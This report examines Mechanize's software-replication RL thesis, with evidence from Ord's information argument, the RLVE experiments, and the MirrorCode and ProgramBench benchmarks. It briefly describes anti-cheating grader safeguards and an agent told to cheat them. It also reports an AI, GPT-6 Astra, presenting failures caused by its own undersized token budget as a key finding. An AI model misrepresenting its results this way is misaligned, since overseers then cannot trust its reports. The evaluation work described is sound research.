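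The company still used replication for some tasks. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a task in which a model writes an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. An emulator is a program that runs software made for another machine. The engineers recorded sequences of button presses from real games. The grader feeds these presses to both the model's emulator and Mesen2, an existing emulator known for its accuracy, and compares the two on every frame. This works because the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same presses at the same moments always produce the same game.

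The task uses Mesen2 as its reference implementation, so it closely resembles those proposed in June. But engineers built this single task by hand, and Yang and colleagues described their approach as quality first and quantity second. They said it was analogous to their commercial work. They also thought a full test of software engineering would include many other activities, such as debugging and working in large existing codebases.

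Salaries give a rough idea of what such careful work costs. Simplify's *Junior Software Engineer*, a job listing for Mechanize, offers $300,000 a year plus equity and a bonus. Over 50 working weeks, that is $6,000 in salary for each week-long task, three times the top of the usual price range. Mechanize therefore had to charge unusually high prices, sell the same task to several labs, or accept losses. At a week per task, the 550,000 tasks of the June plan would take 11,000 engineers a year and cost $3.3 billion in salaries alone. Coding agents may shorten the work, but skilled engineers still made the tasks one at a time.

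### Funding and the Google deal

On 24 April 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. At that valuation, $9.1 million buys less than 2% of the company.

In August, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* explains that Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology, leaving Mechanize independent. The sum could include license fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors, so it was not a purchase price or a new valuation. Google had made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf in 2025, reportedly for about $2.4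 billion.

Google had completed a deal by September 2026, according to a later Business Insider report that Simplify reproduces. Besiroglu had become a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and more than a dozen other former Mechanize employees had also joined Google. Guive Assadi, previously Mechanize's chief of staff, described himself as its chief executive. The report relies on LinkedIn profiles for these moves and does not mention Barnett or Erdil. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) dates Besiroglu's move to August and says Mechanize would probably continue operating.

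The companies did not disclose the final terms. Some news sites described a completed acquisition for $1.5 billion, but that figure comes only from the August talks.

Most of the recruits went to work on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training of a model. Environments are useful there too, since a lab can collect a model's successful rollouts and train another model to imitate them. Google's interest shows that people who can find and test the weaknesses of coding models had become valuable. It is much weaker evidence for the founders' thesis, because a lab that only wanted its models to program better would have had the same reason to hire them.

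### The founders' timelines after June 2025

Around the time of the June essay, the founders told The New York Times that full automation could take 10 to 30 years, according to *ai startup mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*. Erdil's April median of about 20 years is in the middle of that range, so the new thesis about RL had not visibly shortened their timelines.

There is little later evidence. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* found that most of the prominent forecasters it compared had moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but that Besiroglu had not. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date, though FutureSearch does not say whether Besiroglu or Erdil was among them. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that automating software engineering would become one of the most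 valuable uses of language models "in the coming years", but gave no date.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He counts coding as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A company could reach that point and still employ engineers for the parts of the job that Mechanize's founders expected AI to take over last.

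## Tests of generalization and of software replication, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, Mechanize's founders had no experiment to support their claim that variety in RL produces general ability. Four months later, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, challenged the claim in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He argued that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does, and he expected progress to become narrower as labs relied on RL more.

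### Ord's argument about information

Ord measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. During pretraining, the model receives the correct token after each prediction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, this provides about 16 bits at most, and less as the model gets better at predicting the token. Ord estimated roughly 3 bits per token for most of a training run. As a check, he divided the capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its training text of about 10^13 tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

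In pass-or-fail RL, the model gets a single answer after the whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in that answer, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at a 50% success rate and only 0.08 bits at 1%. Even in the best case, a long rollout spreads one bit over a great many tokens:

| Kind of training | Tokens per answer | Information per token |
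|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | up to 16 bits |
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on hard reasoning problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| RL on software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | about 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

The bottom row is based on Ord's guess that about 1 million output tokens would be reasonable for each such task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read.

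The founders' plan calls for even longer tasks. The roughly 490 million pass-or-fail results from its month-long tasks would carry at most about 60 megabytes of information, compared with more than 110 gigabytes for GPT-3's predictions at 3 bits each. Longer rollouts also mean fewer training steps for the same amount of computation. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, a lab that uses 100 times as much computation gets only 10 times as many steps.

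RL had nevertheless produced impressive results by then, and Ord thought this was because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Google DeepMind once hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others faster, but the training usually hindered it. Its Go program was far better than any person at Go but could not have played tic-tac-toe. GPT-3 and its successors, by contrast, had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expected fewer such surprises from RL, with gains concentrated in the subjects that labs had chosen to train on, which is close to the opposite of a GPT-3 moment.

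Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either method. Bits also differ in usefulness, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for learning that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is nearly always useless. Partial credit would raise RL's limit somewhat. If a replication task has 1,000 tests and the model's score is the share it passes, the score carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Over a million tokens, RL's limit per token is still about 300,000 times lower than pretraining's, and Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

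A better reply for the founders is that Ord's figures measure the amount of information, while breadth also depends on what the information is about. The Atari and Go agents became specialists after practicing one game each. The founders proposed training on thousands of environments instead, so the failures of narrow training are weak evidence about whether their approach would work. Resolving the dispute requires an experiment that keeps the amount of training fixed and changes only its variety.

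### Training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments

In an experiment of this kind, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025, *RLVE*) wrote 400 small environments by hand. Each one is a program that generates endless problems of a single type and checks the model's answers. The problem types include sorting a list, filling in a Sudoku grid and finding an antiderivative. The model has to reason out each answer without running code. Once the model gets 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level.

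The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and randomly chose 256 of the others for training. They trained each of four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the rest of the setup the same. Each set included all the environments in the smaller ones. On 2,500 problems from the 50 unseen environments, all four models did better each time the number of training environments increased. A larger supply of problems cannot explain this, because even one environment can generate an unlimited number of them.

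This is direct evidence for the founders' claim. It also weakens Ord's inference that scarce feedback leads to narrow ability, since models with the same training setup generalized further when their tasks varied more. But the same team designed the training and test environments, and nearly all of them are short written problems with answers that a program can check. Practicing 256 such puzzles prepares a model well for another one. The models did not have to use an editor, explore a folder of files or work for hours, as they would in a replication task.

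Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training on their puzzles improved performance on other tasks. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with RL on 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. They then trained it further on all 400 environments. Its average score on six public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 hours of chip time. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

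Variety may not explain all of the difference, because the new training also adjusted its difficulty to the model, which the researchers had found helps by itself. When they kept the difficulty low, a model soon solved every problem and stopped learning, and when they spread it over a wide range, most problems were too hard to be useful.

A further comparison started with a model that had no previous RL for reasoning. Training it on the 400 puzzle environments beat training it on 103,000 difficult mathematics problems by about 2 points. The puzzle-trained model scored higher on the coding and logic benchmarks and on most of the mathematics ones. These results show transfer, but a gain of 2 or 3 points on small models is far less than the founders predicted. The experiments also don't establish how the effect changes with larger models or thousands of environments.

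The work also illustrates how hard it is to get thousands of good environments. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build them, but struggled to get clear instructions, reliable problem generators and robust graders without human help. They left environments that no program can grade, such as creative writing, to future research.

### MirrorCode and ProgramBench

In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that closely resembles the founders' replication tasks. It covers 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools, cryptography software and programming language interpreters. The model must write its own version of each program without access to the internet or the source code.

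The founders' proposal would have denied the model access to the original program. In MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI, the model gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the original on any input. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a user mistypes an option, the model can find out by running the program with a mistyped option. This largely answers the objection that someone would have to work backwards from each program to a complete description.

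The grader then moves the model's code to a separate computer environment that does not contain the original program, so the model can't pass by calling it. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model never sees about a third of them, so a model that only stored the answers to the visible tests would fail. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all the tests, and every character of output must match. Epoch AI also instructed an agent to cheat, and the agent found no way to do so.

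In the best-known result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably calls this near-perfect, but these versions would have earned no reward under the all-or-nothing scheme that the founders proposed.

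Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate when the benchmark was released, at 56%, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%. All the tested models reliably solved small programs, but none solved any of the largest, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

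Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard with different rules, so its scores are not comparable with these. It leaves out the small programs, usually requires solutions in the languages Go and Ada, and limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days, which would have been too short for the 19-day attempt.

Memorization could inflate any of these scores, because the target programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in pretraining. Models rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI's screen found no sign of memorization, and failed on some for which it found signs. Requiring a program in Ada also makes line-by-line recall of the original less useful. These are good reasons to think that recall does not explain most of the success, but a model could still benefit from partly remembering how a program is organized, and Epoch AI does not rule out some effect.

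*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had introduced a similar test in May, with 200 tasks ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. None of the nine models in the original evaluation completed a task, and the best passed 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks, according to daily.dev's *ProgramBench*. The first full solution came the same month. Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two settings, using C at one and Python at the other.

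The models also tended to put a whole program into one very large file, unlike human programmers. A grader that checks only output does not penalize this, even if nobody could maintain the program. Mechanize's founders had said in May 2025 that maintainability is hard to grade, and training on replication alone would not reward models for improving at it.

Neither benchmark shows what training produced the skill it measures. Opus 4.7 may have learned to rebuild programs from replication tasks, from RL on other coding work, from reading code in pretraining, or from a mixture of these. If Anthropic trained the model on many replication tasks, its score shows that a model can learn what it practices, which nobody disputes. If Anthropic used few or none, the score is evidence that other training transfers to replication. That would support the founders' belief in generalization but make replication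 training look less necessary.

### Work without a complete specification

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed giving AI agents the tasks that a person does regularly and repeating the test as models improve. The researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the agents failed every task.

By October, models were doing much better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or returned the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

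The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

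The 65% average somewhat understates what the models could do for Epoch AI, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time. Newer models did not change the overall verdict. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee.

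METR reported a similar divide that month in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some measures but were weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is much like designing a training task, so this result, like Zeng and colleagues' trouble with automatically built environments, suggests that labs will need people to make good tasks for some time.

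AI is getting better at open-ended work, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of these projects, compared with 44% on MirrorCode.

This pattern fits the founders' doubts about how far replication training would reach beyond software, but it doesn't confirm their account, because it could have other causes. Labs may have trained models much more on work that programs can grade. In that case, the founders would expect a wider range of environments to close the gap, whereas Ord would expect labs to have to train separately for each new kind of work. Some freelance projects also require a model to handle video, audio or three-dimensional designs,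 so a low score may reflect trouble with those formats more than poor judgment.

Missing context is another possible cause. A model starts each job without the background an employee has about why colleagues made earlier decisions. Barnett had emphasized this in March 2025. It probably explains some of the failures at Epoch AI, though not the cluttered chart, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow.

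The tasks also differ in how much feedback they provide. In MirrorCode, a model can compare its program with the original at any time and run the visible tests any number of times. GPT-6 Astra had no such reference and had to detect on its own that its token budget was too small. Some of the gap may therefore come from the feedback available during a task, regardless of the model's training.

Comparing released models cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models differ in much more than their RL tasks. A lab could learn more by training two copies of one model with equal computation, one on software replication and the other on a wide mixture of work, and then testing both on office tasks that neither was trained on.
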